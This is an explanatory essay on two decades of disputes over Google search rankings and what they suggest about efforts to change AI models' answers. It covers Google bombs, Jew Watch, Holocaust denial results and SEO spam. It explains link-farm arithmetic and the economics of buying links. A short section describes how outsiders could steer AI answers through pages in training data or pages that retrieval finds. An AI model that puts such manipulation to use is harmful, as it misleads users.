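# What two decades of fights over search rankings suggest about contests over what AI models say

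## How search rankings and AI answers are produced, and who tries to change them

A search engine takes the words a person types and returns a list of web pages in an order worked out by software, called the search ranking. The ranking largely determines which shops, newspapers, campaigners and officials a searcher hears from first, and people with something to gain or lose by it have tried to change it since the 1990s. An AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude returns a written answer instead of a list, and many of the same people now want to change that answer. What they can do depends on how each system works.

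### How a search engine orders pages

Google divides the work of its search engine into crawling, indexing and serving. In the crawling stage, a program called a crawler fetches pages. Because there is no central register of web pages, it finds new ones by following links from pages it has already visited. Site owners can also submit lists of their pages, or ask crawlers to stay away by placing a file named robots.txt on the site. In the indexing stage, software analyses what each page contains, groups near-duplicates, picks one page to represent each group and may store the result in a large database called the index. In the serving stage, software searches the index for pages that match a user's query and sorts them by hundreds of factors, including the user's language and location. Google does not accept payment for a higher ranking or guarantee that any page will appear in its results.

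Sorting is the hard part. A page's owner writes the page, so an engine that only matches words is easy to fool. Google's founders made this complaint in 1998. Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, reported that numerous companies already specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. Their remedy was to judge a page partly by something its owner did not write, namely the links that other pages make to it. They called the resulting score PageRank and defined it for a page A like this:

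PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A. C(T1) is the number of links going out of page T1, and d is a number between 0 and 1, usually 0.85. In words, every page splits its own score equally among the pages it links to. Page A adds up the shares it receives, keeps 85% of the total and gets a small fixed amount on top. Each score depends on other scores, so a computer starts from a guess and repeats the sum until the numbers settle. Brin and Page pictured a "random surfer" who keeps clicking links, now and then gets bored, and starts again on a random page. PageRank reflects how often that surfer lands on A. (To get a true probability, one divides the fixed amount by the number of pages on the web. As printed, the formula gives scores that average about one.)

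Someone can raise a page's score by creating many worthless pages that link to it. A page to which nobody links scores 0.15. If its only link points to a shop, it passes 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13, to the shop. A hundred such pages, which one person could put up in an afternoon, would lift a shop with no other links from 0.15 to about 12.9. By comparison, a link from a respected page with a score of 50 and 200 outgoing links would add only 0.21. Link farms, which are networks of pages that exist only to link, exploit this weakness. Brin and Page had seen a possible defence, which was to give the fixed amount only to a few chosen pages, so that worthless pages start with nothing to pass on. They thought this could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system".

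The clickable words of a link, its anchor text, usually describe the page it points to. Google counted them as a description of that page, in addition to counting the link toward the page's ranking. Brin and Page did this because other people often describe a page more accurately than its owner does, and because an image or a program may contain no text to match. Their first index of 24 million pages held more than 259 million of these link texts. Using anchor text also lets strangers influence what a page appears to be about. Brin and Page noted that the engine could even return a page that had never existed, so long as links described it.

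The early Google combined these signals with simpler ones, such as whether a word appeared in the title and how close together the query's words were. Repeating a word helped only up to a certain count, because the designers didn't want any single factor to dominate. PageRank has changed a lot but is still one of Google's core ranking systems. The company has added systems to favour recent pages when news breaks, to detect spam, and to respond to legal complaints. When Google receives many valid copyright removal requests against a site, it can also rank that site's other pages lower.

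### What the top of the page is worth

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, tested whether a search result's position affects how often people click it, regardless of the page's quality. They recruited 85 people, who installed a browser extension and then searched as usual between September 2023 and January 2024. For each new search, the extension randomly left the results alone, swapped the first and second results, swapped the first and third, or hid advertisements, making any change before the page became visible. Because the arrangement was random, a difference in clicks between arrangements must come from position and not from the quality of the pages.

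The researchers kept 45,625 clicks for analysis, nearly all of them on Google. The top result drew 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it was moved down one place. Two places down, it lost more than half its clicks. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, the top result lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved down one place and both advertisements and the box appeared above it. Whichever result was first drew the most clicks on average, but Google's own first choice did better there than its substitutes, so relevance also had some effect. The researchers recruited participants personally rather than at random, but the European Commission had found a similar loss for a two-place drop in British data, which makes the size of the effect easier to believe.

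A written answer now often appears above these results. Google calls its version AI Overviews. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) sent Google the same set of real search queries in 2024 and again in 2025, so any change had to come from Google rather than users' habits. AI Overviews appeared in 7 countries in 2024 and in 229 of the 243 checked by late 2025. In most of those 229, they appeared on 55% to 70% of queries. In the United States, the share of queries with an AI Overview rose from 42% to 67%.

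Those shares probably overstate everyday exposure. All the queries were in English, and nearly nine in ten came from three research collections made up largely of questions. Worldwide, 60% of questions produced an AI answer, compared with 37% of statements and 12% of searches for a particular website. The share changed far more for Covid than for any other topic, rising from 1% of queries in 2024 to 66% a year later. Aral and colleagues link this increase to the change of US administration in January 2025, but they infer the link from timing, and their rounds of data collection were at least nine months apart. The evidence for the increase itself is solid, and the researchers could find no public explanation from Google for making the change.

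People who get an answer on the search page have less reason to click through to a website. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis in which users clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. Some of that gap may reflect the kind of question that triggers a summary. The AI answers also linked more often to the thousand busiest websites, and less often to small ones, than the ordinary results did. For sites outside the top thousand, being mentioned in the answer now matters more than it did, while a high ranking matters less.

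### Three places where an AI answer can change

Suppose tests found lead in a town's tap water in 2024, the local newspaper covered the story heavily, and the town replaced its pipes in June 2026. If somebody asks an AI model whether the water is safe to drink, the answer depends on the model's pretraining, its post-training and retrieval, and different people can influence each.

In pretraining, a computer adjusts a model's weights (its internal numbers) until the model predicts text well across an enormous collection of writing. Most of what the model can state without looking anything up comes from pretraining. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers all stages of training together and lists more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages collected by OpenAI's own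 crawler, material from partner companies, ChatGPT conversations (subject to users' privacy settings), and text written by earlier OpenAI models. Anyone who can publish a web page therefore has some chance of getting it into the training data. One page among trillions of tokens will usually have little effect, and OpenAI filters for quality and removes duplicates. But it is easier to influence what a model says about a small town's water supply than about a famous subject, because only a handful of pages about the water supply may exist.

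The effect takes months to show. The specification page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a knowledge cutoff, the date its general knowledge ends, of 30 April 2026, and the model reached the European market on 3 September. The training data for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* ran to January 2026, and the model was released on 9 June. For *Claude Fable 5.1*, also from Anthropic, the data ran to June and the release came on 1 September. GPT-6 Astra could therefore report the lead in the water from its weights alone, but not the new pipes.

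Undoing such an effect is harder than causing it. If the newspaper corrects its article, a model already trained on the old version doesn't change. A robots.txt file can only keep out future crawlers. Engineers can't find the article inside the model and delete it, because its influence is spread across the weights. In practice, the company cleans the data for its next model or masks the fault at a later stage.

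Developers usually do that in post-training. They give the model examples of good answers, have people or other models grade its attempts, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. On the water question, the model learns at this stage whether to state a verdict, send the user to the supplier's latest test report, or decline to judge. Outsiders can do little to influence this stage by publishing web pages. The company's staff and the people it hires have direct access. OpenAI, for example, reports that vendors and experienced professionals create some of its training data. Users have limited influence where the company trains on their conversations, and everyone else has to persuade or compel the company.

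A company can repeat post-training without repeating pretraining, so a change at this stage can reach users much sooner. The company can also go back to an earlier version if the change turns out badly. However, training that fixes one answer may unintentionally change others. OpenAI also lets developers keep using a fixed version of a model, so a correction may reach people who use the chat service but not those who use an application built on the older version. Companies also place standing instructions before each conversation. These steer the model's manner in a similar way, and a company can rewrite them at any time.

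Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights. The system looks up web pages when the user asks and writes its answer from them, so news of the new pipes could reach the user within days. A firm that sells water filters could reach the user the same way if its page ranks first for the town's name. Google builds its AI answers using its ordinary search index and ranking systems, so whatever raises a page in search can also help it get into the answer. The model also runs related searches. For the water question, these might cover lead tests, pipe repairs and the best filters, and people can try to get their pages ranked highly for each. Google treats pages made mainly to manipulate its AI responses as spam, just as it does pages made to manipulate rankings.

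Retrieval is the easiest of the three to reverse. A publisher can edit or withdraw the page, or the company can stop using it, and later answers will not draw on it unless copies survive elsewhere. OpenAI runs one crawler for training, GPTBot, and another for ChatGPT's search feature, so a site can allow one and block the other. A change to the site's robots.txt file takes about a day to affect search. The file's rules may not apply when ChatGPT visits a page at a user's request.

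### Who tries, and how to compare them

Five groups have fought over search rankings, and all of them would take an interest in the town's water. Activists, here perhaps a residents' group, want the public to see a fact or a cause, and they organise links, complaints and publicity. Sellers want customers, so the filter company may hire specialists to raise its pages in the rankings or get its product into AI answers. Publishers such as the local newspaper want readers or payment for their work, and they object when a platform keeps both the readers and the money. An individual, say an engineer whom the old articles blame, wants the page corrected or hidden. Governments have the most options, since they can publish, buy, sue, legislate and threaten. The groups overlap. A government that runs news sites abroad, for example, is also a publisher.

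The companies that produce the rankings and answers have interests too. Brin and Page expected search engines funded by advertising to favor advertisers. They also warned that an engine could slightly raise the scores of friendly firms and slightly lower those of competitors, which they thought outsiders would find very difficult to detect. A company's explanation of why it changed a ranking, or refused to, is therefore evidence to weigh, not an impartial ruling.

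The following cases run from link campaigns in the early 2000s to disputes over AI models in 2026. For each one, we ask who acted, what methods they used, how the company responded, and what rule resulted. The rule may be a statute or a court judgment, but it is often a line in a company's policy or a software change that outsiders discover only by testing.

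## Google bombs, Jew Watch and Holocaust denial: when Google began to intervene

A Google bomb is a campaign of links that makes a page rank for a phrase unrelated to its content. In *The Google Dilemma*, the law professor James Grimmelmann (2009) traces the practice to 2001, when Adam Mathes, a college student, noticed that a friend's site ranked first on Google for "Internet rockstar". The phrase appeared nowhere on the site, only in the anchor text of other people's links. Mathes asked his readers to link to another friend's home page with the words "talentless hack", and within a few weeks it ranked first for that phrase.

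### The "miserable failure" campaign

In September 2003 Dick Gephardt, a Democrat running for president, called George W. Bush a "miserable failure". Left-wing bloggers began linking those words to Bush's official biography on the White House website, and it became the top result for the phrase. The biography had almost no competition, because hardly any other page had links with that anchor text. The same links would have made little difference to a search for "president", where many well-linked pages compete.

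As few as 32 sites may have been enough to get the president's biography to first place. By 2005, about 1,000 sites had 2,690 links to it, according to *Deconstructing Google bombs* (Tatum, 2005). Government sites, which had ordinary reasons to link to the biography, made up 43% of these sites. Blogs and personal pages made up another 43%, and most of them had joined the campaign, so only a few hundred sites were taking part even after it became famous. Tatum also asked a class of undergraduates to get a page to first place for "issues that matter", and they succeeded.

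Bush's supporters copied the method. They linked "miserable failure" to the websites of Michael Moore, Jimmy Carter and Hillary Clinton. In April 2004 a law student organised links from the word "waffles" to the site of John Kerry, Bush's opponent that year. Bush still ranked first for "miserable failure" in September 2005, when Mayer (2005), in *Googlebombing 'failure'*, replied to users who thought the result showed political bias by Google. Mayer, then a director at the company, blamed pranksters and disapproved of the practice, but wrote that Google was "reluctant to alter our results by hand" and that she thought such pranks did not harm the overall quality of search.

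Google (2007) announced an automatic fix for Google bombs that January. Its software analysed the pattern of links to identify likely bombs in many languages. A search for a bombed phrase would now usually return articles about the prank instead of its target. Google knew of fewer than a hundred well-known bombs and had not treated them as a high priority. It acted because more and more people believed that the results were Google's own opinion or that its staff had entered them by hand. Google seems to have been more concerned about its reputation than about the harm to search.

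Google had to re-run the software as the web changed, and the software could miss Google bombs. In January 2009 Barack Obama's new White House page appeared on the first page of results for "failure", probably because the White House had redirected Bush's old address to it and the links to that address carried over. In *Detecting Googlebombs*, Matt Cutts, who headed Google's team against web spam, explained that Google had re-run the software in December 2008 and that it had not flagged the word.

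### Jew Watch

In March 2004 Steven Weinstock, a New York real estate investor, searched Google for "Jew" and found an antisemitic site called Jew Watch in first place. It ranked ahead of more than 1.7 million other pages, according to Jewish Journal's *Googling Anti-Semitism* (2004). The fact-checking site Snopes reported that Jew Watch had held the position, with interruptions, since 2001. Tatum found no sign that outsiders had pushed it there, only links within the site itself. Google therefore had no prank to undo, because its software had produced this repellent result by ranking pages in the ordinary way.

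Weinstock started a petition asking Google to remove the site. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, wrote to the company, and Senator Charles Schumer called for a change. Techdirt (2020) notes that the League also told the public that the ranking was unintentional. Google refused. Its spokesman David Krane called the result offensive but told reporters that "the objectivity of our ranking function prevents us from making any changes". In another statement, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Can't Control its Own Engine* (2004), Google claimed that it was "not able to make any manual changes".

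That was hard to believe even then, because Google could edit its results and in 2004 chose not to. In 2002 the web company Search King had sued Google after its PageRank fell overnight from 8 to 4 on a ten-point scale. According to Grimmelmann, Google argued in court, without admitting anything, that it would have had good reason to lower the score by hand, rather than blaming its computers. By 2008 Google had also removed Jew Watch from google.de to comply with German law.

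Google added a notice in the advertising space above the results, under the heading "Offensive Search Results". The company wrote that it too was disturbed by the results, that it did not endorse the sites listed, and that the ranking was objective. Co-founder Sergey Brin also promised the League in a letter to re-examine how Google classified websites, JTA reported.

Activists then changed the ranking themselves. Daniel Sieradski, who edited the website Jewschool, asked bloggers to link the word "Jew" to Wikipedia's article on the subject, and in about a month the article took first place. Tatum counted 2,160 links to it, 87% of them from blogs. Neo-Nazi sites organised links to Jew Watch. Because Google had declined to choose, the result depended on which side could recruit more people to make links. Sieradski's side won, using a tactic that Google officially condemned.

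### What Google stopped claiming

*Our Search* (2004), a page on Google's website, described the company's search as "honest and objective" and claimed that automation made it extremely difficult for people to tamper with results. But when a website called KinderStart sued over its ranking in 2006, Google's lawyers called PageRank the company's "subjective opinion" and denied that an algorithm entirely determined it. They had a practical reason to do so, because a federal court had held in the Search King case that rankings were speech protected by the First Amendment, and an opinion is easier to protect than a measurement.

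In May 2007, Google changed its public wording to match its practice. The Register's *When algorithms attack, does Google hear you scream?* (2009) compared two versions of a page about Google's technology. In the older version, Google wrote that PageRank "performs an objective measurement" of the importance of pages, with no human involvement. In the newer one, it wrote that PageRank "reflects our view" of their importance, and it removed the sentence ruling out human involvement. On its page explaining offensive results, Google had described a site's ranking as "automatically determined" by algorithms, and now wrote that the ranking "relies heavily" on them. In *The role of humans in Google search*, Cutts (2007) denied that the policy had changed. He wrote that the new wording made clear that Google could use human feedback and act against spam by hand, as it had done for years.

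If Cutts is right, the old wording had been inaccurate for some time. In 2008 Udi Manber, who ran search quality, still told *Popular Mechanics* that Google did not manually change search results.

### Rick Santorum and the page that disappeared

In 2003 Rick Santorum, then a Republican senator, compared homosexuality to incest and bestiality in an interview. *Algorithmically recognizable* (Gillespie, 2017) describes how the sex columnist Dan Savage responded by inviting readers to propose a new meaning for the senator's surname. He received more than 3,000 suggestions and put the winner, an obscene one, on its own website. Readers, bloggers and reporters linked to the site, and it topped the search results for "santorum" for nearly a decade.

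"Miserable failure" was mostly a joke for people who already knew to search for it. Savage's page reached anyone who looked up the senator, and it was about the word they had typed. Mitchell (2012), in *Santorum's 'Google problem' isn't Google's problem*, argued that calling the page a Google bomb was therefore wrong, and that the label mattered because it affected whether Google should intervene. Kennedy (2012), in *Thinking about Rick Santorum's Google problem*, thought Google was failing at its core business by leaving a prank at the top of the results.

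In September 2011 Santorum, who was running for president by then, asked Google to remove the site and said he suspected it would have done so for Joe Biden. Google told people with such complaints to contact the owner of the page. Its head of communications added that some users evidently found the site the best answer, since they clicked on it and linked to it. Gillespie points out that this reasoning is partly circular, because the high ranking was itself the news, and every report about it led more people to search, click and link.

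In late February 2012, the site dropped off the first page of results, just after Google had announced 40 changes to its software. A company representative told Danny Sullivan, a journalist who had covered search since the 1990s, that the cause was a change to SafeSearch, the filter for adult material. Yet the Urban Dictionary entry with the same obscene definition had moved up to first place, which a working filter should have prevented. Other specialists suspected a change that favoured official pages, or a spam filter.

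Gillespie doubts that Google singled out the page, and thinks the case is more important if it did not. A rule about adult content or official sources can push down political satire that nobody at the company had in mind when writing it. Santorum got much of what he had asked for, but Savage had no decision to contest, and outsiders could not establish why the page had dropped in the rankings.

### Holocaust denial and the turn to authority

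On 11 December 2016 the *Guardian* reported that Google's first result for "did the Holocaust happen" was a page from the neo-Nazi site Stormfront giving ten reasons why it didn't. Google first responded much as it had in 2004. It said it was saddened that hate groups existed, but that it removed pages only in limited cases such as illegal content, malware and breaches of its rules for site owners (Roberts, 2016, *A Top Google Result for the Holocaust Is Now a White Supremacist Site*).

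Nine days after the *Guardian* story, Google changed course. In a statement carried by Search Engine Land's *Official*, the company said it would not remove pages one by one, but would look for automated fixes where "non-authoritative information" ranked too high, and had already made one. It declined to explain how it judged authority. During the Jew Watch dispute, J. Weekly had quoted Krane describing Google's job as working out "what the Web determines is the best result". Google now accepted that a page could be popular enough to rank first but not deserve to because its content was unreliable.

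It is harder to say whether the December fix worked. People made this search only about 300 times a day, against 15,000 for "holocaust", so small efforts could move the results. A search marketer built a site to compete with the deniers, someone bought advertisements for the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, and news stories about the scandal began to rank. Stormfront slipped to second place and sometimes returned to first. It was gone from the first page by 24 December but back, lower down, by the 27th. Barry Schwartz, another search journalist, suspected a publicity exercise. Sullivan, in *Google's top results for 'Did the Holocaust happen' now expunged*, thought the fix was real but rushed and weak, and that explanation fits the changes in ranking better than no fix at all.

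A broader set of changes, known as Project Owl, followed in April 2017. Google adjusted its ranking to favour authoritative pages and demote low-quality ones. It also rewrote the guidelines for the people it pays to rate search results, asking them to mark down hoaxes and misleading claims. Engineers use these ratings to judge whether a change to the software has improved results overall, not to move particular pages, so the new guidelines changed what counted as an improvement.

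Google later set stricter rules for featured snippets, the boxes in which it displays an extract from a page. According to Google's *How we keep Search relevant and useful*, the company bars snippets that are hateful, or that lack expert consensus on topics of public interest. If one appears anyway, staff remove the box but leave the page in the ordinary results. Google says it has these rules because users can take the special format as a sign of quality.

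### Does the algorithm decide?

Grimmelmann answered, well before the Holocaust dispute, that a computer does what its programmers tell it to. Nobody at Google told the software to put Jew Watch first, but people there decided how much a link should count, and different criteria would have produced a different result. Staff preferences also shape the results because engineers keep adjusting the software until it returns what they think users will find useful. Grimmelmann argues that leaving Jew Watch where it was was a choice, though he does not conclude that it was the wrong one. He adds that critics who call a ranking irresponsible need some idea of what a responsible one would look like.

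Google could accept all of this and still refuse to edit individual results. Manber argued that looking for a general solution is slower but makes the company more disciplined and less biased. Search Engine Land warned that if Google removed sites for claims they could not prove, it might end up having to ban religious ones. Some evidence supports the worry. In December 2016 Google deleted the suggested search "are Jews evil" within hours of a complaint, but The Forward's *Google Yanks 'Are Jews Evil?' Search Suggestion* found that "are Muslims bad", which the same *Guardian* article had mentioned, was still there. In 2009 a racist picture of Michelle Obama came up first in image searches for her name. Gillespie reports that Google refused to remove it and then gave in to criticism. The picture also resurfaced on a different site, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Buys Search Ad For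 Offensive Michelle Obama Image Result* (2009) found the company running an advertisement to explain why it was in the results.

These are good reasons to prefer general rules, but they don't make the rules neutral or show that every exception leads to endless demands. Google removed spam and illegal pages by hand for years without having to grant every other request, because it could cite a guideline or a law. Trouble came from the edits it made because a particular result had become embarrassing.

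An AI company has a weaker case than Google did for saying that the algorithm decided. If someone asks whether the Holocaust happened, the company's product gives one answer, which is closer to a featured snippet than to a list of links. Nobody chose the exact sentence, since pretraining and retrieval affect it too, but the company's staff had to decide in post-training which answers to reward, so the company cannot claim that it had no view about what a good answer would be. Many users would not believe that claim anyway, just as many wrongly took the "miserable failure" result for Google's opinion.

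The case against hand edits still applies to such a company. If it patches one answer after a bad news story, it will have to explain why it left a similar answer about another group alone. A general rule is easier to defend if the company is willing to state and justify it. But a general rule can also change answers that nobody meant to touch, as the SafeSearch change may have done to Savage's page. The company would need to test disputed questions before and after each change to be able to say what happened.

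## The SEO industry against Google's spam rules

Most people who try to change search rankings do it for money. Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing pages and links so that a site ranks higher, and Google has only ever objected to some of it. When Google (2012) announced a spam update, it praised "white hat" work, such as making a site faster or using the words that customers type, and objected to "black hat" work, which uses tricks to rank a page higher than it deserves.

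The contest over those tricks follows a cycle. Somebody finds a tactic that works, agencies sell it, and competitors copy it until search results get noticeably worse. Google then bans the tactic, builds software to detect it and penalises some of the sites that use it. The sellers move on to something the software can't yet detect. Link farms were followed by links bought on genuine websites, and later by whole articles placed on the sites of well-known publishers. The old tactics survive too, and Google still has rules against hidden text and excessive repetition of keywords, both of which were familiar in the 1990s.

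### What a link farm earns and what it risks

A hundred worthless pages can lift a shop's PageRank to about 12.9, but they do far more if the shop links back to all of them. Call the shop's score S and the score of each farm page F:

F = 0.15 + 0.85 × S/100

S = 0.15 + 0.85 × 100 × F

Substituting the first line into the second gives S = 12.9 + 0.7225 × S, so S is 12.9 ÷ 0.2775, or about 46.5. The shop passes its score to the farm pages and they pass most of it back, which more than triples the shop's score without a link from anyone else.

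This farm is easy to detect because nobody outside it links to any of its pages. If Google ignores the farm's links, the shop's score falls back to 0.15, and its owner may buy links on genuine sites instead. A page with a score of 20 and ten outgoing links passes on 0.85 × 20/10, or 1.7, through each link, so 27 such links would bring the shop's score to about 46. Each link looks like an ordinary recommendation. A real ranking depends on much more than PageRank, but this calculation shows why the SEO industry moved from making pages to buying links.

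The buyer also has to consider the risk of getting caught. Suppose a shop pays $2,000 a month for links that bring in $6,000 of extra profit, and a penalty would cost it $15,000 in lost ordinary sales and repairs. Its expected monthly gain is $4,000 minus the chance of a penalty times $15,000.

| Case | Net gain per month | Chance of penalty per month | Cost of penalty | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
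| Established shop, weak detection | $4,000 | 10% | $15,000 | +$2,500 |
| Same shop, better detection | $4,000 | 30% | $15,000 | −$500 |
| Same shop, fewer and subtler links | $2,000 | 5% | $15,000 | +$1,250 |
| Disposable site, better detection | $4,000 | 30% | $1,000 | +$3,700 |

Better detection makes the original links a bad deal for the shop, but the shop can still profit by switching to subtler ones. The owner of a disposable site hardly needs to change anything, because even if Google caught the site every month, the owner would make $3,000 and start another. The agency that sells the links collects its fee even when Google catches them, since the penalty falls on its client.

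### Search King and the right to penalise

Search King, the Oklahoma City company that sued Google in 2002, openly sold links of this kind. Its network placed clients' advertisements and links on highly ranked sites. Google offered a free download that showed any site's PageRank, its measure of the site's importance, and InternetNews' *Search Engine Marketer, Ad Network Sues Google* reported that Search King based its sales on those scores. Google downgraded the network's sites when the network was about three months old, according to Search King's chief executive, Bob Massa.

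Google restored Search King's score in November 2002, but Search King continued its suit "as a matter of principle", as Pinsent Masons' *Google wins search rankings case* put it. In January 2003 the judge refused to order Google to restore the earlier rankings. According to Samson's *Search King, Inc. v. Google Technology, Inc*, the judge thought the First Amendment protected even a score that Google admitted lowering on purpose, because an opinion loses that protection only if it is provably false. The judge added that Google owed no site a particular ranking, or any ranking at all. The court dismissed the case that May.

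Search King's lawyer pointed out that Google held a patent on PageRank, and asked how anyone could invent an opinion. Princeton CITP's *No Injunction for SearchKing* saw no contradiction, since a formula can express an opinion too. Search King's Massa had a better complaint, quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Dismisses Suit Against Google* (2003), that Google had judged and punished his company "without so much as a notice of intent". Under the court's reasoning, Google had no legal duty to give notice.

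American courts have not always sided with Google. In 2016 one let an SEO firm pursue claims over Google's removal of its websites from search results, because the firm alleged that Google had acted to suppress competition rather than out of editorial judgment. The case was at an early stage, when the judge had to take the firm's allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish that Google had done anything wrong. Techdirt's *Court Says Google Doesn't Have A First Amendment Right To Drop A Site From Its Search Results* (2016) called it dangerous to let courts decide what a search engine must include.

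### BMW, J.C. Penney and unequal penalties

In February 2006 Google removed BMW's German website from its index because the carmaker had built doorway pages, which attract searchers and send them elsewhere. According to DW's *Google Removes BMW's German Web Site From Search Index* (2006), the site showed Google's crawler a page stuffed with phrases such as "new cars" and "used cars" but sent visitors' browsers straight to a different page. Cutts named the company publicly in *Ramping up on international webspam* and wrote that, to return, BMW would have to say who had created the pages and give assurances that they would not reappear.

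BMW was back in Google's results within days. Owners of small sites were furious, and many commented on *Recent reinclusions*, the post in which Cutts announced the return. One said his free service had been missing for five months without explanation. Others asked whether the head of the spam team would have told a family business what was wrong with its site. Cutts replied that Google had to weigh removing spam against removing sites that many people search for by name. He also said Google was starting to email owners when it found violations.

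His argument about users is a good one. Someone who types "BMW" is looking for BMW's site, and the results are worse without it. But it means the best-known companies can expect the shortest penalties, even though they can most easily afford to hire someone who knows the rules.

In 2011, *The New York Times* reported that large numbers of irrelevant pages had been linking to the website of J.C. Penney, an American department store chain, and that these links had raised its ranking before the holiday shopping season. Google lowered the ranking substantially, but only after the newspaper had exposed the links and the season was over. The Week's *J.C. Penney's 'tawdry' search scam* quoted a commentator who thought "tens of thousands" of sites were doing the same. This was a guess, but if it was even roughly right, a buyer of links had little reason to expect a penalty.

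### Panda and Penguin

Google could not investigate so many sites one at a time. In February 2011 it changed its ranking software to demote sites that copied other people's work or offered little of use. This update, known as Panda, noticeably affected 11.8% of queries in the United States. Its main targets were content farms, which publish huge numbers of cheap articles on whatever people search for. eWeek's *Google Panda Search Upgrade Goes International* gave the example of eHow, a site with both solid and poor articles. That August, Google extended Panda to most other languages, where it typically affected 6% to 9% of queries (Google, 2011).

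As evidence that Panda worked, Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) cited data from a browser extension that let people block sites from their results. Panda had addressed 84% of the several dozen sites that users blocked most, although Google had not used the blocking data to build it. This is decent evidence that Panda hit sites people disliked, but it can't show how many good sites Panda also hit. According to an archived encyclopedia entry, *Google Panda*, Google's forum soon filled with complaints that sites that copied articles now outranked the originals, and Google asked the public for examples.

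Penguin followed in April 2012 and targeted keyword stuffing and manipulative links. One of Google's example sites had text that software had "spun" into near-nonsense, with unrelated links scattered through it. Penguin affected about 3.1% of queries in English and 5% in Polish, where spam was more common. Cutts (2013) reported in *Penguin 2.0 rolled out today* that a revised version in May 2013 affected 2.3% of English queries in the United States.

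These percentages describe how much searchers' results changed, not how much spam Google removed or how many businesses lost customers. In an exchange quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google Penguin Update 3 Released, Impacts 0.3% Of English-Language Queries* (2012), Cutts explained that swapping one tenth-placed result for another might not count as noticeable, whereas a change in the top five was more likely to.

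### Bad links as a weapon

In Brin and Page's formula, a new link from an outside page can never lower the score of the page it points to. After Google began to penalise sites for suspicious links, a business could buy worthless links to a competitor's site in the hope that Google would penalise the competitor, a practice called negative SEO. It is hard to know how often this worked, because site owners who had bought bad links themselves had an incentive to blame a rival.

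Google responded with the disavow tool, which Cutts announced in October 2012 at Pubcon, an industry conference. Search Engine Land's *Google Launches Disavow Links Tool* reported that selected SEO practitioners had already tested it for several weeks. A site owner could download a list of pages linking to the site, pick out the bad ones and upload a file asking Google to ignore them. Google's *A new tool to disavow links* (2012) said that owners who had received no warning about unnatural links generally didn't need to worry about the tool.

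Practitioners were grateful but suspicious. SEO Book's *Google Disavow Tool* asked why Google didn't simply ignore the links it already considered bad. Site owners had to guess which links those were, and an innocent owner who filed a list might seem to be admitting guilt.

Google adopted much of this view in September 2016, when it announced that Penguin would now discount spam instead of demoting the whole site. Penguin would also update continuously, so owners who had cleaned up their sites would no longer have to wait for the next periodic refresh. Ignoring bad links protects victims of sabotage, because the links the saboteur paid for have no effect. It also makes cheating less risky, because a buyer whose links Google ignores loses the fee but keeps its old ranking. For some offences, Google still uses manual actions, which are penalties its staff impose on particular sites.

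Site owners now have more recourse than Massa did. Google publishes its rules with examples, notifies registered owners of manual actions, and lets them request reconsideration once they have fixed the problem.

### Where optimization becomes gaming

Malte Ziewitz of Cornell University did fieldwork among SEO consultants in the United Kingdom for a study published in 2019. Kozlowska (2021), in *Rethinking Gaming*, summarises his argument that the usual picture of honest users and cheats who "game the system" is too simple. Google calls some optimization good and some bad, but leaves much of the boundary unclear and sometimes moves it. Consultants have to decide for themselves which side a job falls on and justify that decision to clients. Ziewitz calls this "ethical work" and considers it a normal part of dealing with any system that scores people or their businesses.

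Google's link rules support his point. A paid link is spam unless the page's code marks it as sponsored, so that Google won't count it as a recommendation. Exchanging links is spam only if it is "excessive", and Google gives no number, so a consultant who arranges five exchanges for a florist can't look up whether that is too many. Some violations are still obvious, such as BMW's pages, which showed one thing to Google and another to customers.

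The three policies that Google (2024) announced on 5 March 2024 also depend heavily on purpose:

- Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed web address to exploit its old reputation, for example by putting casino pages on the former site of a medical organisation.
- Scaled content abuse means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. An older rule had covered automatically generated text. The new one applies however people or machines produced the pages, because Google could no longer always tell.
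- Site reputation abuse means publishing another company's pages on an established site, with little oversight, so that they benefit from the site's standing. Google gave publishers until 5 May to comply.

The third policy caused the most difficulty, because newspapers earn money from coupons and product recommendations written by outside partners. Google now publishes detailed examples. It would probably accept a coupon section that a newspaper edits, labels and links from its home page, but act against an unsigned article about CBD oil, copied from a marketplace and hidden on a business magazine's site. Under pressure from the European Union, Google has stopped applying manual actions for this policy to results shown in the European Economic Area. It may instead rank such pages separately from the rest of the site, and eligible site owners can take disputes to mediation.

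Google keeps expanding its spam rules as the SEO industry expands. Ziewitz reports in *Interrupting Platforms* that the SEO consultants he studied now also offer to influence chatbots. Since 2026, Google's definition of spam has included attempts to manipulate its AI answers.

### Did the results get better?

The most careful attempt to find out is *Is Google Getting Worse?* by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024). They wrote 7,392 queries such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", and collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They collected results first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, a period with eleven substantial Google updates. They looked in particular for affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a reader clicks and buys something. Such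 links are legitimate, but they give a reviewer a reason to care more about ranking than about testing the product.

Of the pages that Startpage returned, 29% had affiliate links, compared with 42% for Bing. In a large sample of popular web pages, the share was only 2.35%. Part of that gap reflects the queries, which asked for reviews, and reviews often carry affiliate links. A better comparison is with a basic research search engine that searched the same sample by matching words and ignored most of what SEO firms try to influence. On the same queries, 18% of the pages it returned had affiliate links. On the commercial engines, higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average and used more repetitive language.

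Google's updates quickly removed many spam sites from the results and reduced the number of affiliate links on the most heavily monetised pages, but that number crept up again between updates. By the end of the year, Google had less affiliate spam than at the start, and Bing had improved even more, from a worse position. But the pages on all the engines had become steadily more repetitive in their vocabulary. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that search engines and spammers took turns gaining a temporary advantage.

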